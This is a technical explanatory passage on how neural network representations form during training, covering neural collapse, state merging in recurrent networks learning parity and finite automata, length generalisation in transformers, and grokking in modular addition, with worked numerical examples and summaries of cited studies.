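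Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found in *From Parallel to Sequential* that Muon can recover the usual order when each step uses only a small batch of training examples. Small batches make the gradient noisy. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, it reverses a weak mode's update more often than a strong mode's, so the strong mode grows faster on average. In their experiments with image and language models, smaller batches also led to representations with lower effective rank. The noise may not always be enough, since the simplified Muon in the routing experiment also used batches and still produced no shared representation.

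## Do all inputs of one class end up at the same point?

On small, easy datasets, long training can bring all the training inputs of one class almost to a single point in the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. On larger and harder datasets, the inputs of a class usually remain well spread out. The two-point theory predicts that two inputs with the same target can merge. Neural collapse is a stronger claim because it covers whole classes and specifies where they end up relative to one another.

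### The four parts

Papyan and colleagues studied the terminal phase of training, which begins when a network classifies every training example correctly. The loss can still fall in this phase because the network can become more confident. They observed four changes in the last hidden layer and the output layer that follows it:

- The representations of each class approach their average, the class mean.
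- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them.
- The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's answer for an input becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Researchers measure the first change by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) divides the average squared distance of the representations from their class means by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. In the earlier digit example, the two threes ended at (2, 4) and (2, 5) and the eight at (6, 1). Suppose a second eight ends at (6, 0). Every image is then 0.5 from its class mean, a squared distance of 0.25. The class means are (2, 4.5) and (6, 0.5), each at a squared distance of 8 from the overall mean. The ratio is 0.25/8, or about 0.031.

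*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) uses a different version, which counts only the spread along directions in which the class means differ and divides the result by the number of classes. It gives 0.008 for the same four images. Rupa uses a cut-off of 0.01 for most ReLU networks, and with that cut-off the images would count as collapsed by this version but not by the other.

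### An even arrangement of classes

The angles in the second change follow from symmetry. Take K vectors of length 1, pointing from the common centre to the class means, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. The vectors add up to zero because they start at the centre. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, so

c = −1/(K − 1).

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that the arrangement occupies K − 1 dimensions. Three class means form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.

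| Number of classes | Cosine | Angle between class means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

Under complete neural collapse, all the class means are equally far apart, so the representations no longer reflect which classes resemble each other. In the linear network that named living things from their properties, the canary ended up closer to the salmon than to the oak, but under neural collapse the two distances would be equal.

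### Why collapse can minimise the loss

Most theories of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model. It keeps the output layer but replaces the rest of the network with one vector for each training input, which gradient descent can move freely. The loss usually includes a penalty on the squared size of these vectors and of the output weights. This penalty stands in for weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step.

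In this model, any spread within a class increases the average squared length without improving the fit. Suppose we move both threes from (2, 4) and (2, 5) to their mean, (2, 4.5). The output layer is linear, so the new output is the average of the two old ones. The usual losses are convex, so the loss at the average output is never higher than the average of the two old losses, and the fit can't get worse. The average squared length falls from 24.5 to 24.25, and this drop of 0.25 equals the variance within the class.

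Rupa uses the model to estimate how long the collapsed vectors should be. Suppose each class's representation and its output weights have the same length, r, and the same direction in the even arrangement. The output is then r² for the correct class and −r²/(K − 1) for each of the others. With targets of 1 and 0 and a penalty of strength λ, the loss for one class is

(r² − 1)² + r⁴/(K − 1) + λr²,

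which is lowest when

r² = (K − 1)/K · (1 − λ/2).

For ten classes and a small λ, r² is about 0.9 and r is about 0.95. The outputs are then 0.9 and −0.1, and a bias of 0.1 in the output layer would make them 1 and 0.

This calculation assumes the even arrangement, but Rupa cites proofs that neural collapse is the model's only global minimum. The proofs cover both the squared loss and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. According to *CÆNL* (2026), which reviews this theory, the other stationary points are saddle points under similar assumptions, so gradient descent should not get stuck at them.

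However, the model contains no images, so its prediction is the same whether two classes look alike or completely different, and even if the labels are random. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out another difference: the model applies weight decay directly to the representations, while real training applies it to the network's weights.

### Comparison with the two-point theory

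The two-point theory includes the distance between inputs. If each class has its own output neuron, the targets of any two classes are √2, or about 1.41, apart. With equal effective learning rates and A_high = 0, the representations of two inputs from different classes end at a squared distance of 1.41 if the inputs are one unit apart, and 5.66 if they are four units apart. The theory therefore predicts that classes with similar inputs end up closer together, which contradicts the even arrangement.

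Adding weight decay to the two-point theory removes part of the disagreement. Weight decay shrinks both the encoder's stretch and the decoder's slope, so the difference between their squares, which plain gradient descent conserves, decays to zero. The representations of two inputs with the same target then slowly merge, even if they would have stayed apart without weight decay. But the distance between classes still depends on the distance between inputs, because weight decay penalizes the encoder's stretch rather than the representations themselves. The even arrangement arises only if the encoder can place every class wherever the output layer requires it without increasing the penalty.

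### A hypothesis for other layers

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a more general pattern, the canonical representation hypothesis. It concerns a table of weights W that turns one vector of activities, hₐ, into another, h_b. On each side of W they compare three tables, which show

- how far the representations extend in each direction, E[hhᵀ]
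- how strongly the loss gradients g vary in each direction, E[ggᵀ]
- how strongly the weights act in each direction, WᵀW on the input side and WWᵀ on the output side.

E stands for the average over the training set. The hypothesis is that training makes the three tables on each side proportional to one another, giving three relations per side and six in all.

The proposed cause is a balance between noise and weight decay. Gradient noise from small batches spreads the representations out in the directions in which the gradients vary, while weight decay shrinks them in every direction. By the end of training, the representations should extend only in directions that affect the loss. If two images of the digit 3 differ in a way that doesn't matter to the decoder, weight decay should remove that difference from their representations.

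Ziyin and colleagues found all six relations around the last layers of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They state that the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in certain settings. They expect it to hold less well in early layers, where the weight updates keep varying in many directions. Some of the relations also depend on weight decay, and if weight decay is weak, they may take longer to appear than networks are trained in practice.

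### When collapse begins

A network can classify every training example correctly without being close to collapse. Rupa trained a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, and it classified every training image correctly from epoch 10 on. After 200 epochs with cross-entropy, the within-class ratio was still about 0.1. Rupa then switched to the squared loss, and the ratio fell below 0.01 at epoch 310. In a separate run that used cross-entropy for all 600 epochs, the ratio never fell below 0.076.

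During the main run, the average length of the representations dropped from about 27 to 1.06. In repeated runs of the same network on the same data, the representations collapsed at similar average lengths, with a standard deviation of less than 8 per cent of the mean. Rupa calls the average length at collapse the feature-norm threshold. It varied widely between combinations of network and dataset.

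| Dataset | Fully connected network | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.05 | 5.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.52 |

(The fully connected networks on the last two datasets had to meet only a looser criterion, a ratio below 0.05.)

Changing the width or the weight decay mostly affected when collapse happened. Networks with 1,024 neurons per layer collapsed after 257 epochs, compared with 383 for networks with 128. Across a tenfold range of weight decay, collapse took between 290 and 380 epochs, but decay five times stronger than the standard setting prevented it.

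Rupa tested whether short representations cause collapse by multiplying the last hidden layer's weights by 0.3 or 3 just before the switch to the squared loss. The average lengths started at 4.9 and 48.7, compared with 16.2 in the unchanged network, yet all three versions ended close to 1.1 and collapsed at about the same time. This fits the definition of the ratio, which doesn't change when every representation shrinks by the same factor. The length also didn't signal collapse any earlier than the training loss did. A value near 1 probably reflects the choice of loss, since the calculation above gives 0.95 for targets of 1 and 0 and would give a larger value for larger targets. The threshold is therefore a convenient marker of collapse in this set-up, but other losses may well have different thresholds. Rupa also tried CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset, but none of three training configurations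 produced a valid collapse.

Some contraction starts much earlier. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, tracked the within-class ratio in every layer of several image classifiers. Compared with its value after the first epoch, the ratio rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. This division appeared early in training and remained stable. They then replaced the later layers with a small output layer and continued training. The smaller networks reached similar accuracy to the full ones.

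### Do deep networks prefer fewer directions?

Garrod and colleagues extend the unconstrained features model by placing several linear layers after the free vectors. They train it with cross-entropy and no weight decay, and find that depth favours arrangements with a lower rank than neural collapse.

An arrangement with fewer directions can reach a lower loss because it produces larger outputs from matrices of the same size. Suppose there are ten classes and the output is a product of five matrices, each of size 1, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The even arrangement uses nine directions, so each matrix has nine singular values of 1/3. In the product these become (1/3)⁵, which gives the product a size of 1/81. An arrangement with only two directions has two singular values of about 0.71 in each matrix, and its product has size 1/4, about 20 times larger.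 Larger outputs make predictions more confident, which lowers the loss once every training example is classified correctly.

Garrod and colleagues prove that neural collapse is no longer the best solution with three or more such linear layers and at least four classes, although it remains a local optimum. As the number of layers grows without limit, the best arrangement within a restricted family spaces the classes equally around a circle. With ten classes, neighbours are 36° apart, whereas neural collapse puts every pair of classes 96° apart. The images of each class still share one point, so only the equal separation between all pairs of classes is lost. Garrod and colleagues suggest that such solutions may generalise worse, because they trade smaller angles between classes for greater confidence.

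In their experiments with ten classes, the effective rank of the outputs fell as depth increased. But they prove that random starting weights in very wide networks push early training towards neural collapse, which may explain why collapse is common in practice. Architecture matters too. *CÆNL* describes a proof that, for certain ResNets and transformers with weight decay, the best solutions get closer to collapse as depth increases.

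Representations of one class can collapse by the usual measures yet grow more varied by another. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) borrows the functional connectome from brain research, where it maps which regions are active together. As training progressed, the connectomes became more variable within each class, and the class averages moved apart without staying equally spaced. Many neurons also stopped responding to particular classes.

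### Networks that do not collapse

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, point out that the original experiments already showed a strong effect of dataset difficulty. By their reading of Papyan and colleagues' results, the final within-class ratio was around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet with 600 images per class. At a ratio above 1, images typically lie further from their own class mean than the class means lie from the overall centre. The network can still separate the classes if most of this spread lies in directions that the output layer ignores.

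Zhu and colleagues also divide each class's spread by the length of its mean vector. The average ratio was 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 they trained on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet, a figure they take from Cui and colleagues. On ImageNet, the spread was larger in classes that were harder for the network. This gap between easy and hard classes widened as they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They suggest that common practice also prevents collapse, because training usually stops early and random changes to the images, such as cropping, add variety within each class.

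Hill and colleagues looked for collapse in networks already trained on large general datasets. They trained ResNet-50 further on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and BERT, a language model, on online comments and pairs of sentences. The within-class measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed fairly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

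The size of the vectors makes this result harder to interpret. Each image's vector had 100,352 numbers, which matches ResNet-50's 2,048 channels at 49 positions in the image. The standard ResNet-50 output layer receives only each channel's average over those positions. If the vectors did include every position, two images with birds in different parts of the frame would have different vectors even if the output layer received the same averages for both.

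Brain recordings are also evidence against complete collapse as a general rule. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* concludes that classes do not each shrink to a single point in either deep networks or the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

### When different classes merge

A more damaging kind of collapse brings different classes to the same point. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study networks that learn a vector for each image and each label, and are trained to make each image's vector match its label's. If all these vectors are at one point, they match perfectly and the loss is zero, but the network can no longer tell the classes apart.

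Their effective theory moves the vectors directly. If every image belongs clearly to one class, the classes don't interact. Each label settles at a weighted average of its own starting point and those of its images, so the final distances between classes depend on the random start. Now suppose that a fraction r of the images is ambiguous and has to match every label. These images settle at the average of all the labels, v̄. For a label vᵢ to stay still, it must satisfy

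vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r v̄,

which is possible only if vᵢ = v̄. Any positive r therefore eventually brings all the labels together.

Ordinary images approach their labels at a rate γ, while the labels approach one another at a rate of about γr, where r is the fraction of images that are ambiguous. If 5 per cent are ambiguous, the labels approach one another about 20 times more slowly than the images approach their labels, so the network first learns to classify and later loses the ability. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose training accuracy rose quickly and then declined.

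Two changes to training prevented this decline on MNIST, and the distances between labels levelled off above zero. The vectors passed through an extra linear layer before being compared, and stop-gradient held one side of each comparison fixed while the other moved. Ordinary classifiers don't need these changes, because their targets are fixed and merging two classes would cause errors.

### Does collapse extend to test data?

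Collapse on the training data doesn't generally carry over to new data. If every test image of a three landed exactly on the mean of the training threes, a collapsed network would classify all of them correctly. A network that makes mistakes on test images therefore can't have collapsed completely on them. Hill and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hui and colleagues, which concluded that collapse occurs on training data but not on held-out data. In Hill and colleagues' own experiments, the measure of collapse differed by less than a factor of ten between training and held-out data, but neither set had collapsed.

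Collapse on the training data also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on new data. *CÆNL* cites an analysis of shallow ReLU networks in which collapse occurred but the networks generalised poorly when the signal in the data was weak. Sciandra and colleagues cite work on delayed generalisation which found that networks can generalise without collapsing.

Reducing the spread within classes can still improve test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty that acts mainly on pairs of images from the same class whose representations are unusually far apart. It raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.9 to 72.3 per cent. When they changed the penalty to pull all images of a class together, without allowing for normal variation, accuracy reached only 71.6 per cent.

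## How can merging representations teach a network a general rule?

A network that reads sequences one symbol at a time can learn a rule that works at any length if training merges the representations of sequences that require the same outputs whatever symbols follow. In a 2025 study, van Rossem and Saxe trained networks on streaming parity, the task of reporting whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. The training sequences had at most 10 symbols, but some of the trained networks gave correct answers at length 10,000. The loss counts only errors on the short sequences, so it doesn't directly reward correct answers on longer ones.

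### Recurrent networks and finite automata

A recurrent network updates a hidden vector after each symbol. If xₜ is the symbol at step t, then

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

outputₜ = D(hₜ)

where F and D use the same weights at every step. The representation of a sequence is the hidden vector after its last symbol. The parity network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU neurons, and it trained on the squared loss without weight decay.

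A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It starts in one state, and each symbol moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Each state has an output. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing, so the same two states work for sequences of any length. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) constructs recurrent networks for a wider family of such tasks and shows that the hidden layer doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence.

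Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from a trained network by running the network on all the training sequences and treating each hidden vector as a state. They counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the representations. They found which state comes next by adding a symbol to a sequence, and used D to get each state's output.

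### Why sequences that share a state behave alike

The table shows the correct outputs for four short sequences and for some of their continuations, where 0 means even and 1 means odd.

| Sequence | Output now | After adding 0 | After adding 1 | After adding 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 00 and 11 have exactly the same hidden vector. The next vector depends only on the current vector and the new symbol, so 001 and 111 also share a vector, and so do 0010 and 1110. The network will therefore produce the same output for both sequences whenever the same symbols follow them. This does no harm, because their correct outputs are also the same. If 00 and 01 shared a vector, at least one of their outputs would be wrong.

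In other tasks, two sequences can have the same output now but still need different states. Suppose the network must output 1 when the number of ones is a multiple of three, and 0 otherwise. The sequences 1 and 11 both have output 0, but adding another 1 to each gives 11, with output 0, and 111, with output 1. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, describe the general result, known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Under this theorem, two sequences share a state in the smallest automaton for a task exactly when every continuation gives them the same correct output.

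Shared states let a network handle sequences longer than any it trained on, because each new symbol leads to a state it learned in training. Suppose a network has trained on sequences of length 1 and 2, and that 00 and 11 share a state with 0, while 01 and 10 share a state with 1. For the sequence 1101, the first two symbols lead to the state of 0. The next 0 leads to the state of 00, which is the same state, and the last 1 leads to the state of 01, which is the state of 1. The output is 1, which is correct because 1101 contains three ones, an odd number.

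Van Rossem and Saxe argue that once the learned automaton is finite, it must be correct at every length if the training data include all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's own automaton, which is 2 for parity. This guarantee is too strong, because an automaton with 22 states could track both parity and length up to length 10, then output 0 for anything longer. It would fit all the training data but fail from length 11 on. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove that finite experience determines the rule of a learner with finitely many states, but that the length of the training sequences needed grows with the number of spare states. For parity, a safer condition is that every sequence of length 10 shares a state with a shorter one, as in the example above. Every longer sequence then ends in a state already reached in training.

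Merging can't produce rules that need unlimited memory. To reverse a sequence, a network has to store every symbol, so no two different sequences can share a representation. He and Wu instead combine a learned finite-state controller with a separate, hand-built memory. They trained the system on sequences of at most five symbols. With a larger memory added after training, it reversed a sequence of a million symbols without error.

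### When two states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe adapted their two-point theory to sequences. Because symbols are discrete, two different inputs can't be arbitrarily close together, so the new version drops the distance between inputs and lets the two hidden vectors move freely. It also has a separate decoder map for each continuation in the training data, because the network must give the right output after every one.

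If the correct outputs of two sequences differ after any of these continuations, the final distance between their representations is greater than zero. If the outputs always agree, the representations merge when A_high is negative. For N continuations,

A_high = H₀² − N · (η_h/η_y) · S₀

where H₀ is the starting distance, η_h and η_y are the effective learning rates, and S₀ is the squared slope of the decoder between the two representations at the start, averaged over the continuations. As in the original theory, the representations merge if they start close together compared with the steepness of the decoder.

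Small initial weights bring representations closer together at every step, much as they do at every layer of a deep network. Suppose each step multiplies the squared distance by a factor G below 1. If m is the length of the shorter sequence and n the length of the shortest continuation, H₀² is roughly proportional to Gᵐ and S₀ to Gⁿ. The condition becomes

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. The table assumes that C is 1,000 and n is 0, which means that the data include the outputs for the two sequences themselves. Each row after the first changes one number.

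| Continuations, N | Factor, G | Shorter length, m | N · G⁻ᵐ | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 3 | 56 | no |
| 7 | 0.5 | 8 | 1,792 | yes |
| 7 | 0.1 | 3 | 7,000 | yes |
| 255 | 0.5 | 3 | 2,040 | yes |

Pairs therefore merge only if they agree on all future outputs and their sequences are long enough, and mergers begin only with enough data and small enough initial weights. The amount of data probably matters less than the formula suggests, because the formula treats every continuation as if it had the length of the shortest one. With small weights, long continuations start with much gentler slopes and add little to the total.

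In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of representations that merged agreed on all future outputs. If pairs had merged at random, about half would have disagreed. However, a network that fits the training data could hardly have produced any other result, because two sequences with the same hidden vector get the same output. If both outputs are correct, the sequences have the same parity and will always agree. Van Rossem and Saxe's measurements of sequence length are a better test of the theory. Among pairs that agreed on all future outputs, mergers appeared only once the shorter sequence passed a certain length.

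### Memorising first, merging later

At the start of training, the small weights give all sequences nearly the same hidden vector, so the extracted automaton has few states. The automaton then grows into a tree in which every sequence has its own state. A complete tree for sequences of up to 10 symbols has 2,047 states, including one for the empty sequence. This tree amounts to a list of memorised answers, with no rule for an eleventh symbol. When the training loss reaches zero, states begin to merge, and the network generalises once the automaton becomes finite.

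The original two-point theory can't explain the tree, but in the version with a fixed centre, agreeing representations can separate if one moves faster than the other. Their speeds are likely to differ in a recurrent network because a sequence passes through the recurrent weights once for each symbol. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore expect a representation's effective learning rate to increase in proportion to the length of its sequence.

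For example, the sequences 1 and 10110 both contain an odd number of ones. Suppose their representations both start at 0 on a line and have to reach 1 to give the right output, and the decoder stays fixed. If each moves at a speed proportional to its remaining distance, with rates of 1 and 5, their positions are as follows.

| Time | Position of 1 | Position of 10110 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
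| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The two separate because the longer sequence gets ahead, and meet again when the shorter one catches up. If the rates are equal, the theory predicts that the distance between agreeing representations only shrinks.

The trained networks followed this pattern. Pairs whose sequences differed more in length were more likely to move apart before merging. The later fall in the number of states came entirely from agreeing pairs that had separated earlier. The average distance between pairs rose throughout training, so the fall was not caused by all the representations moving closer together.

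The theory includes no noise and no penalty on large weights, so mergers in the model require neither. It relies on the linear approximation, which became less accurate as the representations moved apart. For pairs that later merged, the linear term of the decoder was still, on average, at least ten times as large as the next term.

### A sudden jump and leftover states

Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights, and tested each network on 30 sequences of length 100. Every network fitted its training data. With too little data or weights that were too large, accuracy on the long sequences was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With enough data and small enough weights, accuracy jumped to 100 per cent across a sharp boundary. During a single training run, the loss fell for all tested lengths at the same time. In their theory, there is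 little in between because, while the tree has open ends, long sequences lead to states that training never shaped. Once every path leads back into the learned states, the network gives correct outputs for sequences of all lengths.

The automaton usually has more states than necessary. Short sequences often fail to merge, and so do some pairs of sequences that are long enough to merge, perhaps because their representations never get close together. The parity network ended with far more than two states. Van Rossem and Saxe recovered the two-state automaton by applying Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for combining states with identical future outputs. They suggest that animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of the same algorithm, which would complicate comparisons between brains.

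The results were similar for tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states and for networks that used tanh instead of ReLU. A sudden step in the output function made the process noisier but did not prevent mergers. All these tests used small networks and tasks that a small automaton can solve.

Sharing a state can become a disadvantage if the task changes. If 00 and 11 have merged and 11 later needs a different answer, the decoder can't change one output without changing the other. Park and Choi looked for a similar problem in language models. They taught the models a broad arithmetic rule, then gave them examples of a subgroup that had to follow a different rule. The models often changed their answers for other numbers too, even though training still included the earlier examples. These results are consistent with shared states but don't establish them, because the experiments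 measured answers, not hidden representations.

### Merging and accuracy in other recurrent networks

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) had already seen states merge during training. They trained tanh networks on seven simple languages, such as all strings of a's and b's that never contain three a's in a row. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on new strings within one or two epochs, but training continued for about 20 more. For six of the languages, the number of states in the automaton extracted from the network tended to keep falling during those extra epochs, despite some sudden rises.

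Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging. In their networks, much of the merging happened after they had become accurate, whereas the parity network generalised only when its automaton became finite. A network can therefore be accurate while it still has redundant states. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that growing weights push tanh neurons towards their limits of −1 and 1, which leaves only a finite number of possible hidden vectors. This can't fully explain the mergers in the parity network, because its ReLU neurons have no upper limit.

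Merged representations can also differ slightly, since the cutoff allows it. These differences could add up over thousands of steps and put the network in the wrong state. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows that some networks can't correct such errors. In an affine network, each symbol multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and adds another vector, and neither the matrix nor the added vector depends on the hidden state.

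Suppose a single hidden number h is 1 for "even" and −1 for "odd". An input of 0 must leave both values unchanged, and the only straight-line function that does this leaves every other number unchanged too. If an error moves h from 1 to 0.9, it stays at 0.9. A curved function can correct the error. For example, tanh(2h) has stable values near 0.96 and −0.96. If an error of 0.1 moves h from 0.96 to 0.86, one step shrinks the error to about 0.02.

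Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity, counting in cycles of six, and tracking the order of three items, using sequences of up to 60 symbols. They then tested the networks on sequences of up to 1,000. Two kinds of network whose updates depend on the hidden state stayed at least 90 per cent accurate at length 1,000 on all three tasks. Affine networks varied widely. Some also reached 1,000 on parity, but most failed much earlier on the other tasks. They failed when the hidden vectors within each state became too spread out relative to the distance between states. These figures come from the best settings in a search, so they don't show how often an ordinary training run succeeds.

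In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) found that an affine network can learn the right automaton and still give wrong answers. In one task, a network tracked one of five items as each symbol rearranged them. It was perfect at the training length of 32 but no better than guessing at step 512. Howe then removed the vector that each symbol adds to the hidden state, leaving only the multiplication. Networks trained this way were still perfect at step 512.

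Howe also trained networks with the added vector and set it to zero only after training. In the smallest networks able to solve each task, this restored accuracy in 18 of 20 cases across parity and three rearrangement tasks, so the correct automaton was already present. It worked in only two of five networks that had to count in cycles of three. Training with the added vector also moved networks away from an exact solution when they started from one. Howe suggests this happens because cross-entropy rewards ever larger outputs, which these networks can produce only through the added vector. The squared loss in the parity study does not reward ever larger outputs.

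### Transformers

A standard transformer has no recurrent map. It processes all the tokens in a sequence through a fixed number of layers, so merging two representations doesn't create a path back to an earlier state. Van Rossem and Saxe cite work in which transformers failed to learn parity for sequences of arbitrary length.

Applying the same layers repeatedly gives a transformer some of the advantage of a recurrent network. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a list of swaps between five people, each holding a different-coloured ball, and had them report who held which ball at the end. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the balls, would solve the task at any length. All the models in the table were trained on 2 to 10 swaps, and the recurrent ones applied their layers once per swap. The table shows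 the percentage of examples in which each model got all five balls right.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent transformer, 1 shared layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Recurrent transformer, 4 shared layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |

Even the best recurrent models scored close to chance with 40 to 80 swaps. Accuracy also depended on the input format. When several tokens described each swap and the model received their absolute positions, the one-layer recurrent model solved only 0.3 per cent of examples with 11 to 19 swaps. The gradual decline differs from the sudden jump in the parity study and suggests that these models had not learned a closed automaton. But Jung and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count hidden states.

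Van Rossem and Saxe counted states in a one-layer transformer they trained on subtraction modulo 96, where numbers wrap around after 95, so 5 − 9 is 92. This is one of the tasks on which networks show grokking, or generalisation long after they have fitted the training data. The number of distinct states in the attention matrix, which determines how much each token uses information from the others, first rose and then fell, as in the recurrent networks. The hidden layer showed no such pattern. In a second experiment, on modular addition, the number of attention states again rose and fell, while the number of hidden states kept growing.

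The evidence for merging is weaker here than in the recurrent networks because the number of states counted depends heavily on the cutoff distance for treating two states as the same. Van Rossem and Saxe set this cutoff at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. With a much larger cutoff, they counted a single state throughout training, and with a much smaller one, they counted every possible state. They also don't explain how merged attention patterns would produce a general rule, since the argument about paths leading back to earlier states applies only to recurrent networks.

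## Why can generalisation come long after memorisation?

A network can fit its training data quickly by changing mainly its later layers, while hidden representations that also give correct answers for unseen inputs take much longer to form. The resulting delay in generalisation is called grokking. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent early, but accuracy on unseen data stays close to guessing before rising steeply, sometimes hundreds of thousands of steps later. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. Researchers still disagree about what changes during the delay and why.

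### Adding numbers with vectors

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built a simple model in which each number a has a trainable vector E_a, its embedding. The model adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, so its output for a + b is Dec(E_a + E_b). Each total has its own target, unrelated to the others, so the targets don't show that 14 lies between 13 and 15. The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different additions, counting a + b and b + a as one.

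Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9, and the network has learned these embeddings:

| Number | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) | (5, 2) |

The embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to (6, 2), and so do those of 6 and 8, which means the four points form a parallelogram. The decoder receives the same vector in both cases, so if it has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, it also outputs 14 for 5 + 9. If the embedding of 9 were (5, −2) instead, the sum would be (6, −2), a vector the decoder may never have been trained on.

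The representation of a pair of numbers here is the sum of their embeddings, so a parallelogram is a merger of two inputs with the same target. Because different pairs share embeddings, some mergers force others. Suppose training merges 0 + 4 with 1 + 3, and 1 + 5 with 2 + 4:

E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃

E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄

Adding the two equations and cancelling E₁ and E₄ gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. A network that has trained on 0 + 5 will therefore also answer 2 + 3 correctly. With three more training sums (0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3), the numbers 0 to 5 must lie at equal intervals along a line. Seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to fix this arrangement. (Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list contains 2 + 4 twice.)

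Even a perfect arrangement of the representations doesn't determine every answer. If the inputs go no higher than 9, only 9 + 9 makes 18, so a network that hasn't trained on that sum has no basis for predicting the target.

### The slowest rate sets the time

To predict when the parallelograms form, Liu and colleagues replace the real loss with an effective loss that depends only on the embeddings:

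ℓ = (1/N) Σ ‖E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n‖² / Z, where Z = Σ ‖E_k‖².

The first sum runs over all N cases in which two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), have the same total. The embeddings are normalised so that their mean is zero.

Without Z, training could reduce the loss to zero by shrinking all the embeddings to one point. Dividing by Z means that shrinking them doesn't lower the loss, because halving every embedding divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four. Gradient descent on ℓ also keeps Z constant and the sum of the embeddings at zero. If all the embeddings were at one point, a sum of zero would put that point at the origin, making Z zero. Since Z is constant, this can't happen unless all the embeddings start at the origin.

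This protection comes from how the effective loss is defined. The formula includes a force that pulls together pairs with equal totals, but no force between pairs with different totals. In a real network, merging 6 + 8 with 6 + 7 would cause errors that separate the two pairs.

Any departure from even spacing is a combination of independent patterns, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. Two rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line doesn't disturb the parallelograms. The next smallest rate, λ₃, which Liu and colleagues call the grokking rate, determines how long the embeddings take to line up. The time is roughly 1/λ₃, or 1/(λ₃η) steps at learning rate η. The table gives the values for the numbers 0 to 3 when Z = 4.

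| Training sums | λ₃ | Time, 1/λ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2, 1 + 1 | 0 | never |
| 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same four, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 | 1 | 1 |

The four sums in the second row already fix the arrangement, but adding the last two doubles the speed.

For ten numbers, λ₃ is usually zero if the training set contains less than about 40 per cent of the sums (22 of 55). Above this critical fraction, more data makes λ₃ larger and generalisation faster. Trained networks showed a similar change at about 40 per cent, although the theory only roughly matched the number of steps they needed. The critical fraction depends on the task, and was about 50 per cent when the network learned to combine rearrangements of three items.

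### Fast decoders memorise

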